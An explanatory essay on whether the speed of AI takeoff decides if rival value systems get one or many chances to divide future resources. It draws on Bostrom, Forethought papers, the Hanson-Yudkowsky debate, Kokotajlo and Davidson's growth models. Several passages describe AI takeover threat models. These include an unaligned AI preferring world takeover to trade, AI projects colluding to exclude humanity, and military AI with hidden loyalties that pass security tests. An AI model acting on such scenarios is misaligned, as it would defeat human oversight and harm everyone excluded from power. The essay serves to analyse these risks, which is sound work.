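# Does the Speed of the AI Transition Decide Whether Rival Value Systems Get One Chance or Many to Divide the Future?

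## What is to be divided, and what could end the chance to divide it

Artificial intelligence far beyond human ability could open up more resources than people have ever had to divide. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe what would follow if such systems arrived this century. Machines would do almost all labour and research, the economy would grow many times faster than it does now, and within some years self-replicating spacecraft could begin to settle other star systems. They estimate that between 10^18 and 10^20 stars are within reach if no alien civilisation stands in the way, compared with over 10^11 in the Milky Way.

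People disagree about what future resources should be used for. A value system is a view of what makes the future good, together with the people or AIs who would spend resources on it. Its share is the fraction of future resources that its holders control, or that others use on its behalf. A minority value system is one whose holders have only a small part of the world's power or wealth. Some writers expect the holders of rival value systems to settle their shares once, in a short period around the arrival of very powerful AI. Others expect many chances to bargain over a long period. Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly AI advances and whether one country or company comes to dominate the rest.

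### Why a small group might get nearly everything it wants

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a society with two moral camps. Most people hold fairly common-sense views, and a flourishing civilisation in one galaxy would give them almost everything they hope for. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge a future by its total wellbeing and therefore want as many happy lives as the universe can hold. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, each camp gets a future close to the best possible by its own standard. This is true even though the majority keeps only between roughly a ten-millionth and a billionth of the stars, on the star counts above.

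Suppose the utilitarians start with 1 per cent of everything, near and far, and offer their 1 per cent of the Milky Way for the majority's 99 per cent of the distant galaxies. The majority has reason to agree, because it gains a little more of the one place it cares about and gives up something it had almost no use for. It might hold out for better terms, since it knows how much the utilitarians want the galaxies, but many possible deals would suit both sides better than no deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the utilitarians to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can end up with most of them while owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money.

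In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) calls such exchanges moral trade, which he defines as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals and somewhat about poverty, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor and thinks animals do not matter morally. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and in return he agrees to stop eating meat. Both think this makes the world better. Either can withdraw at any time, and they ask each other once a year how it is going. Such an arrangement can work between friends, but strangers dividing galaxies would need a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because breaking it is impossible or would bring no benefit.

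How much a group's share matters to it depends on how the value it gets rises with resources. If its values are linear, each extra unit of resources counts as much as the last. With total resources R and a share s, the group gets value proportional to s × R, so a group whose share falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent loses half the value it would have had. Total utilitarianism is linear in this sense, since twice the resources can support twice as many happy lives. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a 2025 summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's companion essay, also uses it as its example of a view with no upper limit on attainable value.

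With satiable values, some fixed amount k is nearly enough, so any share of total resources R above k/R will do, and that threshold falls towards zero as R grows. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that paying every human being $40,000 a year out of 5 per cent of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. After ten more doublings, with the same population, the same guarantee would cost about 0.005 per cent of output. They argue that the aim for values like these should be to secure a share above zero. A ruler who cares only slightly about animal welfare may allow factory farms while the world is poor but will abolish them once doing so costs almost nothing, whereas a ruler who does not care at all will never abolish them.

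A minority with satiable values can bargain badly and still do well, provided somebody with resources cares a little about what it wants. If its values are linear, it loses in proportion to the share of resources it gives up.

The galaxies bargain works because one side is satiable and the other is linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect two linear value systems to gain little from trade, because if each has its own very particular best use for matter and energy, neither can do much better than keep what it has. But someone who values only bliss and someone who values only wisdom, for example, might jointly create beings who have both, which would give each more of what they value than splitting the resources evenly. Two groups devoted to rival gods could not combine their goals this way, however similar they look from outside.

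People's values can also change as they get richer. Once their ordinary wants are satisfied, they may turn to wants that have no limit, such as owning galaxies for their own sake, and the majority would then have a reason to keep what it would once have given away. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the same bargaining procedure could therefore satisfy many people today with little sacrifice by others, but fail to do so later. Timing would matter for this reason even if nobody became strong enough to dictate terms.

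### When the chance to bargain is open, and when it ends

Every trade has a default, which is what happens if the parties make no deal. In Ord's account, nobody freely accepts an arrangement that is worse than the default by their own standard. If the stronger side can simply take the galaxies, its preferred outcome is already the default, so it has no reason to trade for them.

A window is a period in which a group can obtain or improve its share by bargaining. It is open while the group has something that others need or cannot take. Workers have their labour, soldiers and officials have their cooperation, and a small country may have territory that is too hard to conquer. Advanced AI especially threatens the first two. Bostrom and colleagues point out that machines could replace almost all human labour, and that automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in place without the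 support of elites or the public. A group that loses its leverage this way has lost its window, even if stronger parties keep bargaining among themselves for another century.

For everyone, the window closes when shares stop changing. That is a special case of lock-in, for which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman supply a careful definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is for them AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) Lock-in of some feature of the world happens at a given time if two conditions hold:

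- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability.

Lock-in, as used here, does not require that change be impossible. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it by what is "almost impossible to change", and Finnveden and colleagues object that this requires specifying who could make the change and what options they have. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), prefers their definition for a related reason. A ruler who could give up power at any moment, but never will, leaves the future about as settled as one who cannot.

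Human extinction would be a lock-in event. Finnveden and colleagues also give a less obvious example that involves no single ruler, in which many independent groups send settlers into space in different directions and worldwide coordination can never happen again. They also identify global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower set than before and will very probably stay within it. Shares can be locked in while values still change, and vice versa. Two blocs with permanent borders might keep changing their minds about how to use their territory, and the followers of one victorious creed might quarrel for centuries over who owns what.

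MacAskill describes several routes by which shares could stop changing. A single power might dominate the rest. Or conditions might become defence-dominant, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to take, so even weak owners keep what they have. The settlement of distant star systems could have this effect. Shares could also become fixed gradually. A government that has secured its position for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If it can happen, the last real chance to bargain may pass long before anyone could observe that shares have settled.

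### Speed, lead and the number of powers

Arguments about windows often run together three things that can vary separately.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. It is abrupt if it takes weeks or months and gradual if it takes years or decades. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) surveys other usages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes, hours or days and "slow" for decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is slow only compared with the growth that follows. Some people also say "slow" when they mean smooth, a usage that *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*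 criticises. A smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a jerky one, because AI would be speeding up AI research from early on.

A lead is how far one actor is ahead of the next, in time or in capability. An extreme lead is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, gives his definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". What is sufficient depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

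The third variable is how many powers remain. An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. The single actor could be a dictator, a company or a democratic world government.

A fast takeoff can leave several leading projects level with each other. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machine intelligence might make the economy double within months, but he expects progress to be spread evenly enough that no project gets far ahead of the rest of the world.

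A slow takeoff can end with a single power. Grace observes that a wide gap may open without any sudden jump if one project keeps growing faster than the others. If two economies start at equal size, and one grows at 10 per cent a year while the other grows at 5, the first will be about ten times as large after fifty years and about a hundred times as large after a hundred years.

Many groups can hold power even when one has a large lead in technology. A company far ahead of its competitors might sell its systems to organisations all over the world, each of which uses them for its own goals. The AI may then have "taken over the world" in some sense, in Grace's phrase, while much of society still makes the decisions. This is one form of technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's discoveries through sale, copying, leaks or theft.

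Even the number of powers does not determine what a minority receives. Bostrom and colleagues allow that either many influential actors or one slightly generous ruler could ensure that values that can be fully satisfied with few resources get their due. They also separate concentration, in which wealth and influence become more unequal, from permutation, in which they pass to different people. A permutation could ruin a group without changing the level of inequality. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that when few people hold power, fewer moral views have anyone to trade on their behalf. But they add that where power is dispersed, a majority could vote to ban what a minority values most.

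### One narrow moment, or many later chances

On the first answer, groups settle their shares in one short period. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid AI progress would force the world to decide many questions quickly, including the rights of digital beings and who gets the resources of space. Human institutions work much more slowly, and there would be little time for long deliberation or trial and error. MacAskill expects the technologies that make lasting control possible to arrive within years or decades of one another, so the world might move "quite suddenly" from an open future to one whose course looks clear. Bostrom argues that the first project to reach superintelligence could also stop all the others. If so, the period might be even shorter, and only one party would decide. A minority with no leverage at that point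 would get whatever the winners chose to give it.

The second answer starts from how technology spreads. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano argues that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. War may restrict this sharing, but he expects coalitions to form until at most a handful of factions compete. If several powers last and the transition takes decades, groups could keep trading resources and revising old agreements as they learn what they want. Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that when total resources are about to grow by orders of magnitude, seizing a grossly disproportionate share brings little extra value and risks a ruinous conflict. Finnveden and colleagues describe how such shared decisions might gradually become fixed as people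 reflect for hundreds of years and grow surer of their values, with no sharp point of lock-in. A minority that got poor terms in one round could try again in the next, provided it still had something the others wanted or could not take.

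## The argument that a fast takeoff leaves one deciding moment

The best-known case for a single deciding moment comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether one AI project could get to "dictate the future". Going by the summary in Grace's guide, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. One project starts its takeoff before the others. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap between that project and the next, the leader finishes before any rival begins.
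2. The leader is then so much more capable than everyone else that it has a decisive strategic advantage.
3. It uses this advantage to stop rivals from catching up, and becomes a singleton, Bostrom's word for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.
4. The values of whoever controls the singleton decide what future resources are for. Every other value system gets whatever share the winner chooses to give it.

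Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its rival, which is within the range of a few months to a few years that Bostrom finds for some earlier technologies. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before its rival starts. If takeoff lasts five years, the rival is four and a half years into its own takeoff when the leader finishes.

The difference in capability matters as much as the dates. If takeoff doubles a project's capability twenty times, the project becomes about a million times more capable. After the three-month takeoff, the leader is therefore about a million times as capable as a rival that has not begun. If the same twenty doublings are spread evenly over five years, one happens every three months, so a leader six months ahead is two doublings ahead, or only four times as capable as its rival.

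Bostrom points out, however, that if takeoff accelerates, a project that started just behind the leader could still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. If ten of the twenty doublings came in the last six months of the five years, the leader would finish about a thousand times ahead of a rival six months behind. A long takeoff with a very fast ending could therefore also produce a single winner.

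### How fast takeoff might be, and how much would leak

Bostrom expects a short takeoff because of a feedback loop. In his account, an AI's rate of improvement equals its optimisation power (roughly, the skilled effort going into improving it) divided by its recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to his preceding chapter, describes a crossover point after which the AI supplies much of the effort, so each improvement helps it find the next. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to fall. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely and a slow one is possible.

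AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes Bostrom's middle category of takeoff as lasting months or years. That overlaps with his range for the gap between projects, so even on his figures a rival might begin its takeoff before the leader finishes its own. Grace adds that before crossover, most of the improvement in the leader's AI comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The feedback loop can only start to separate the leader from everyone else once the leader's own AI is doing much of the work.

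Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008 and on stage in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself until it is far more intelligent than anything around it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes him as expecting this to take weeks or hours, but he says in the debate that the argument would still hold if it took two years.

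His most extreme example has one state developing "researchers-on-a-chip" a single day before anyone else. If machines that could build things atom by atom already existed, he suggests, these researchers could upgrade their own hardware and within two hours be thinking a million times faster than a human. At that speed, a day's lead equals about 2,700 years of thought. The example depends heavily on the manufacturing technology, because without it the researchers would have to wait for new chips like everybody else.

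Hanson thinks such stories leave out how much any small group depends on the rest of the economy. In the debate he lists conditions that narrow the gap between winners and losers. Competitors copy what leaks out, shared standards make leaks easier to use, and firms that buy parts from one another share one another's gains. His favourite example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned a group that would use its tools to make better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing its competitors. Hanson concludes that tools need thousands of small insights, most of which come from a large community of builders and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he says that the literature on innovation also shows many small advances and only an occasional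 big one.

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's inventions did too little to improve the inventors. He thinks the important factor is how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve its own abilities, and a better AI might help design its successor far more than a better mouse helped Engelbart with his next invention.

They also disagree about which past events to compare AI with. Hanson considers three great jumps in growth: the arrival of modern humans, farming and industry. Modern humans displaced their nearest rivals almost completely, since there was little chance to copy or trade. He estimates that farming spread about half through conquest by the first farmers and half through copying and interbreeding by their neighbours. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but Edinburgh, an early centre, did not take over the world. Hanson thinks the winners' advantage shrank because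 information began to leak more easily. Yudkowsky thinks AI will resemble the first case because only that jump came from a better mind. Three cases are too few to settle the disagreement, and both men can explain all of them.

Yudkowsky also observed in 2011 that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and borrowed little from one another, much as species do not share genes. This was a fair point about small research teams at the time, but it is much weaker for developers who train similar systems on similar hardware and sell access to the results. Hanson accepts that one group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough needed to emulate human brains when computers were already far cheaper than human workers.

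Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. If technology progresses smoothly enough, no project pulls away from the rest, even when all of them keep secrets. If progress comes in sudden jumps or is naturally hard to share, one project can come to dominate even when all of them try to share. In the middle case, a project that hoards its discoveries will pull ahead through compound growth, while one that trades them will control only a small part of what follows. Whether there is one deciding moment then depends on how the leading projects behave. Hanson warns that fear can end sharing, because once a substantial group believes that a technology race is a total war, others may have to treat it as one.

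Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that when a leader built the kind of AI that Bostrom describes, its rivals would be only a little weaker, not limited to today's technology. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly weaker AI first. This weaker AI would already have transformed the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the stronger AI would bring.

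That is a good reason to expect weaker systems to come first, but it doesn't show that many different groups will own them. One company could build the whole series and keep the best versions for its own use. Small leads can also grow. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects capability to grow superexponentially during an intelligence explosion (its percentage growth rate would keep rising), so a country slightly ahead could soon have a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, also disputes the idea that trade, theft and coalitions will keep rivals close behind.

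In a 2014 article, the philosophers Cotton-Barratt and Ord give commercial reasons why a slow takeoff favours many powers. A company that develops human-level AI is likely to license copies for different uses, and its competitors have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect this to keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term, though they are not sure that having many powers is better overall. Under the existing balance, a minority keeps only what it has, which may be very little. A reader of the article thought that several powers might let more parties be represented, but also saw a greater danger of arms races and conflict.

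### Whether a leader could stop its rivals, and would want to

In his contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano estimates that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would take it to $10 trillion, which he still calls a modest fraction of world output. With only a 1,000-fold increase, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. The increase needed depends on the starting budget, so a project that already spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same size.

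A reader objected that a project would not have to outproduce the world if it controlled the right part of the world, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, or if it could steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano answered that governments are more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm is to rob everyone else without serious consequences. He sees more danger in a sudden change in which resources are valuable. If AI research capacity quickly became most of what mattered, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. He also agrees with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. The two therefore agree much more about what would follow from an abrupt takeoff than about whether to expect one.

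Governments could change who the winner is. Bostrom expects large powers that foresee an intelligence explosion to want to monitor or take control of the projects involved, though they might overlook a small project that was secret from the start. Carl Shulman, in a passage Hanson quotes in the debate, doubts that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a project in private hands. If a government took over the project, there would on this argument still be one winner, but its values would be those of the state or of whoever controlled it. A religious minority that can vote in that country would have some influence over the outcome, but the same minority elsewhere might have none.

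A leader also has to want to use its advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that does not share human values and has just gained a decisive lead might value trading at 10 units and taking over the universe at 1,000. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an agent with linear values would see the choice. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton, and a reader of Grace's guide illustrates one reason, human risk aversion. A government offered an even chance of world domination or its own destruction would probably decline, whereas an AI interested only in the total resources it could win might accept.

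Hanson adds that most competition today takes place under peace and property law, and that winners rarely do much harm to others by spending their gains. This is reassuring about a firm that still needs customers, suppliers and courts, but offers little reassurance about one that no longer needs anyone else.

### Why the result might last

If the winner fell from power after twenty years, other groups would have another chance. Past regimes have fallen because rulers died, their heirs disagreed with them, or enough soldiers and officials refused to obey. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill explains how AI could remove each of these weaknesses.

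MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives this AGI authority over the robots and AI systems that do police and military work. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places in case an enemy destroys one. Because working systems learn and change over time, the power occasionally reloads the original version to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

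Rulers might also stop dying. In MacAskill's example, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s, or trains an AGI to imitate him closely, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later generations might not bring new ideas, because most new beings would probably be AIs whose preferences somebody had designed. If they were designed to approve of their ruler, the ruler would not need to watch them.

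The winner does not need all this technology on the first day, since lock-in escape velocity requires only enough security at first to prepare for a longer period of security. MacAskill expects the first measures, such as surveillance to stop people from making biological weapons, to have respectable reasons behind them. He also notes that a ruler who might live indefinitely has a selfish reason to entrench the existing order, even without an ideology to protect.

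This argument assumes that the winner can make an AI keep the goals it was given. A project that has raced through takeoff in three months may not know how. In what Yudkowsky considers the default outcome, the AI improves itself haphazardly, and its values drift until it becomes clever enough to protect them. There would still be one deciding moment, but the values that determined how the future was divided might not be those of any human group.

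These methods would work for several powers as well as for one. MacAskill points out that an individual country could lock in its own institutions and then hold a stable share of global power, or make treaties that AI enforces. A slow takeoff that leaves five powers could therefore end in five permanent regimes. A minority inside one of them would have no second chance there, however many other regimes there were.

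### What a single winner does to minority values

A singleton could take anything that groups outside the ruling circle owned, so it would have no reason to offer them anything like the galaxies bargain. MacAskill lists the loss of such gains from trade as one of the harms of any dictatorship.

The number of powers also affects whether anyone in power holds the minority's view. Suppose that 1 per cent of people hold it and that chance determines who controls each power. The probability that at least one ruler holds the view is 1 per cent with one power, about 10 per cent with ten equal powers, and about 63 per cent with a hundred. The view's average share of resources is 1 per cent in every case, because a single ruler who held it would control everything.

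Without trade, people with linear values might therefore be indifferent between one power and many. With trade, they should prefer many, since even a small holding gives them something to exchange. People with satiable values should prefer many in either case, because almost any presence is enough for them. Real rulers are not a random sample of people, however. MacAskill thinks that people who become global dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, which would make the odds worse for most views.

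Having several powers helps a minority only if some of them care about it or need something from it. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which AI projects advance side by side, trade improvements, reach a compromise that excludes humanity, and then take over together.

### A winner with time to think

One real advantage of a single winner is that nobody would be hurrying it. Rival powers have to decide early which resources are worth seizing, and they may have to act on values they have barely examined. A secure winner could leave the distant galaxies alone for a thousand years while it studied ethics and listened to every school of thought. A minority whose view is correct but unfamiliar might do better under a patient winner than among ten hurried rivals.

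The winner could also decide to share. One reader of Grace's guide imagines a singleton that only enforces a few rules, such as bans on murder and torture, and leaves the rest of society alone. Yudkowsky says in the debate that the builders of an AI should not give it their own political or moral opinions. He wants the AI to work out what humanity would value after reflection, and to act on the parts with the most coherent support. This proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, would give a share to people who have no power to demand one, but a value that few people would hold after reflection might receive very little.

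Hanson reads Yudkowsky's vision less kindly, as one in which the builders of an all-powerful AI would probably tell it to love them, their descendants, their associates and their values. Yudkowsky rejected this account of his views. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or reflect carefully, but considers such reflection less likely than in an open society. Moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views to people who reject them, and a dictator never has to meet such people. The winner could still be a patient judge, but nothing except its own character would make it patient, and a minority could influence that character only before the takeoff.

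### A single power without a fast takeoff

Power can also become concentrated while AI improves slowly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a state today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or talk. Advanced AI could remove this need in three ways:

- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
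- The leaders of an AI project could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others then buy and install, including military robots that pass every security test.
- A few officials or executives could keep for themselves AI with superhuman ability in planning, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

Exclusive access to superhuman ability is easier to keep if the AI is far ahead of its rivals, so that route fits best with a fast takeoff. Replacing the army requires no lead. A government could do it over fifteen years with equipment that every other government also has, and each purchase might look like ordinary modernisation.

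A coup in one country does not by itself create a world government. If several states are similarly strong, the new dictator still has to bargain with the others. The outcome is unipolar only if the country already dominates or later comes to dominate. Groups inside the country, however, lose their chance at a share of the future when the machines obey one person. If the machines are secretly loyal to that person, the decisive act might have come years earlier, when somebody trained the system, and those groups would not know they had lost until the coup.

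## Growth models of how a lead becomes dominance

A takeoff that lasts for years gives rivals time to catch up, but it also gives the leader time to pull further ahead. Two models compare the strength of these effects. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looks at research projects that keep some of their discoveries secret. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, looks at whole economies and asks whether one country could outgrow all the others without attacking anybody.

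### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In Kokotajlo's 2019 model, several projects discover ideas and either hoard each one or publish it for everyone to use. The more ideas a project has, counting the public ones and its own hoard, the faster it finds new ones. The project with the largest hoard therefore pulls away from the second-best, even if the other projects together discover far more. Kokotajlo built the model to answer people who thought one project could dominate only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

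He assumed the kind of takeoff that Christiano expected, in which the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster. On his reading of the last three centuries of war, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. At that faster pace, the lead needed would shrink to between about four months and three years. He thought a project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying would still happen at roughly human speed, and because investors or a government might support it for five years without sales. He put the chance that one project would become able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

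The other projects might form a coalition and share their ideas. Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face, so it is harder to pool than trade is. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project with a decisive lead. But for a minority, a coalition with many members would be a very different winner from a single company.

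Some months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has hoarded 30 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 10 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's current position. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival discovers 100 a year, it needs less than four months. The leader's lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths, even though it still has the same 30 extra ideas.

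A faster pace shortens the lead a project needs in years, but not in ideas. By Kokotajlo's rule, a decisive lead is 30 years at 10 ideas a year or three years at 100 ideas a year, which is 300 ideas in both cases. A project that enters takeoff with a hoard of 30 ideas must therefore add 270 that its rivals don't find. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader makes only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

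The result depends on how much of its progress the leader makes by itself. Suppose every project keeps its ideas to itself and doubles its stock of them each year. A leader that is three years ahead has 800 ideas when its rival has 100. Three years later, the leader has 6,400 and the rival has 800. The gap has grown from 700 ideas to 5,600, but the leader is still three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, even though the distance between them grows.

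In the case he considers more realistic, 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public and only 10 per cent are its own. Suppose the leader starts with 30 ideas that its rival lacks and now gains 100 a year, while the rival gains only the 90 public ones. After three years the leader's lead has doubled to 60 ideas, but its lead in time has fallen from three years to eight months, which is how long the rival would need to find 60 ideas.

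Kokotajlo therefore withdrew the claim that a leader would have a good chance of keeping its lead through a takeoff spread over many projects. He still thinks leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common, and that a project which kept one through takeoff would probably have a decisive advantage. He also thinks a single corporation could gain that advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. It might gain control of a government without fighting it, by using its technology to make its lobbying and activism far more effective.

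This correction weakens the case for a single winner in slow takeoffs where most discoveries are public. Much of the original argument still applies where a few companies do most of the research and publish little of it.

### When larger economies grow faster

Davidson presents his model in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies that grow at the same constant percentage rate keep their relative sizes forever. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all cognitive and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more labour, which it cannot do with human workers. More labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour. Together with the feedback loops that economies already have, this would make growth superexponential. He illustrates it with the formula

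Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size affects growth. An economy that follows this formula grows at a rate of k × Y a year, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two blocs of countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/6000, the larger bloc initially grows at 1 per cent a year and the smaller at about 0.67 per cent.

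| Year | Output of larger bloc | Output of smaller bloc | Larger bloc's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both blocs grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would have 60 per cent in every row. Under the formula used here, the larger bloc is growing at 100 per cent a year by year 99, while the smaller is growing at about 2 per cent. The formula makes the larger bloc's output infinite in year 100, so some physical limit would have to end this growth earlier. The hundred-year timescale is arbitrary, since a k ten times as large would produce the same changes in ten years.

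The smaller bloc needs 50 years to reach an output of 60, so it starts 50 years behind and is still 50 years behind in year 90. As with the two cars, the lead in time stays the same while the gap widens. Davidson gives an example closer to present conditions. If one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the larger is 14 years ahead. If they later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and has more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

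For most of this period the two blocs look fairly balanced. The smaller bloc's share of output falls from 40 to 33 per cent in the first 50 years, but from 14 to 2 per cent in the nine years after year 90. Its leaders could reasonably believe for decades that they had time to negotiate.

This kind of dominance might not last. Davidson points out that the leader would eventually approach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others could then catch up. He thinks the leader could prevent this by using its temporary advantage to gain a permanent one, for example by taking the resources of the solar system. If it didn't, the smaller bloc might get another chance to bargain after a long period of weakness.

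### Four objections

The first objection is that countries trade, so the relevant economies are trading blocs. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the other 75 per cent traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. In the example above, blocs starting at 75 and 25 per cent would reach about 95 and 5 per cent after 72 years. The United States could not easily negotiate a better outcome, because its share would shrink towards zero if it refused to trade.

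Davidson replies that a country or bloc could still outgrow the rest if it began with more than half of world output. An eightfold rise relative to everyone else, like Britain's between 1500 and 1900, would take the United States to about 72 per cent of world output and China to about 67 per cent. He also calculates that the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together already pass 50 per cent, though the total on his rounded figures is only about 50.5 per cent. Without Australia, the smallest of them, the bloc would fall to about 49 per cent, so even a small member would have a lot of bargaining power at the beginning.

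A second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Semiconductors are the hardest case because making them takes many steps in different countries. Some steps depend on a single firm, such as the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print advanced chips. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what these firms know.

Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but doubts that it would stop a determined leader. If a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, slowing its growth without reducing its output. If its economy was going to double every year or faster, a few weeks or months of slower growth might be worth accepting. The threat of withdrawal alone might get it a trade agreement under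 which it could keep outgrowing its partners.

This reply treats all of the rest of the world's losses as equal. ASML or a similar firm could wait a few months and sell to whichever developer was in second place. Davidson himself makes this point in a later exchange with Kokotajlo, and thinks such firms might demand a large share of the profits. Kokotajlo expects a company with superintelligent AI to get around such a firm by buying it, hiring its employees or paying its suppliers to build the same machines. Davidson thinks replacing the firm would still take many months. A small country might therefore benefit more from having one firm that nobody can quickly replace than from a large army.

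The third objection, which Davidson finds most convincing, is technological diffusion. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods. Developers can train their own AI on the answers of a rival's system, and engineers can take apart a robot or a chip. Followers can even learn from an announcement. When OpenAI introduced its model o1, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer a question, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build.

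Ordinary commerce would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to people who have these resources. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory as they built new robots. Those robots would then be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the work, the Germans might also keep most of the profit.

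To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that both buyer and seller wanted. Each sale makes an American company richer, but it also teaches foreigners something and so reduces America's later share of world output. Davidson thinks preventing such sales would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and he isn't sure that any government would make it. He thinks those most likely to do so are a small group that has seized power in a coup and a bloc of American allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China might do the same to outgrow the American allies.

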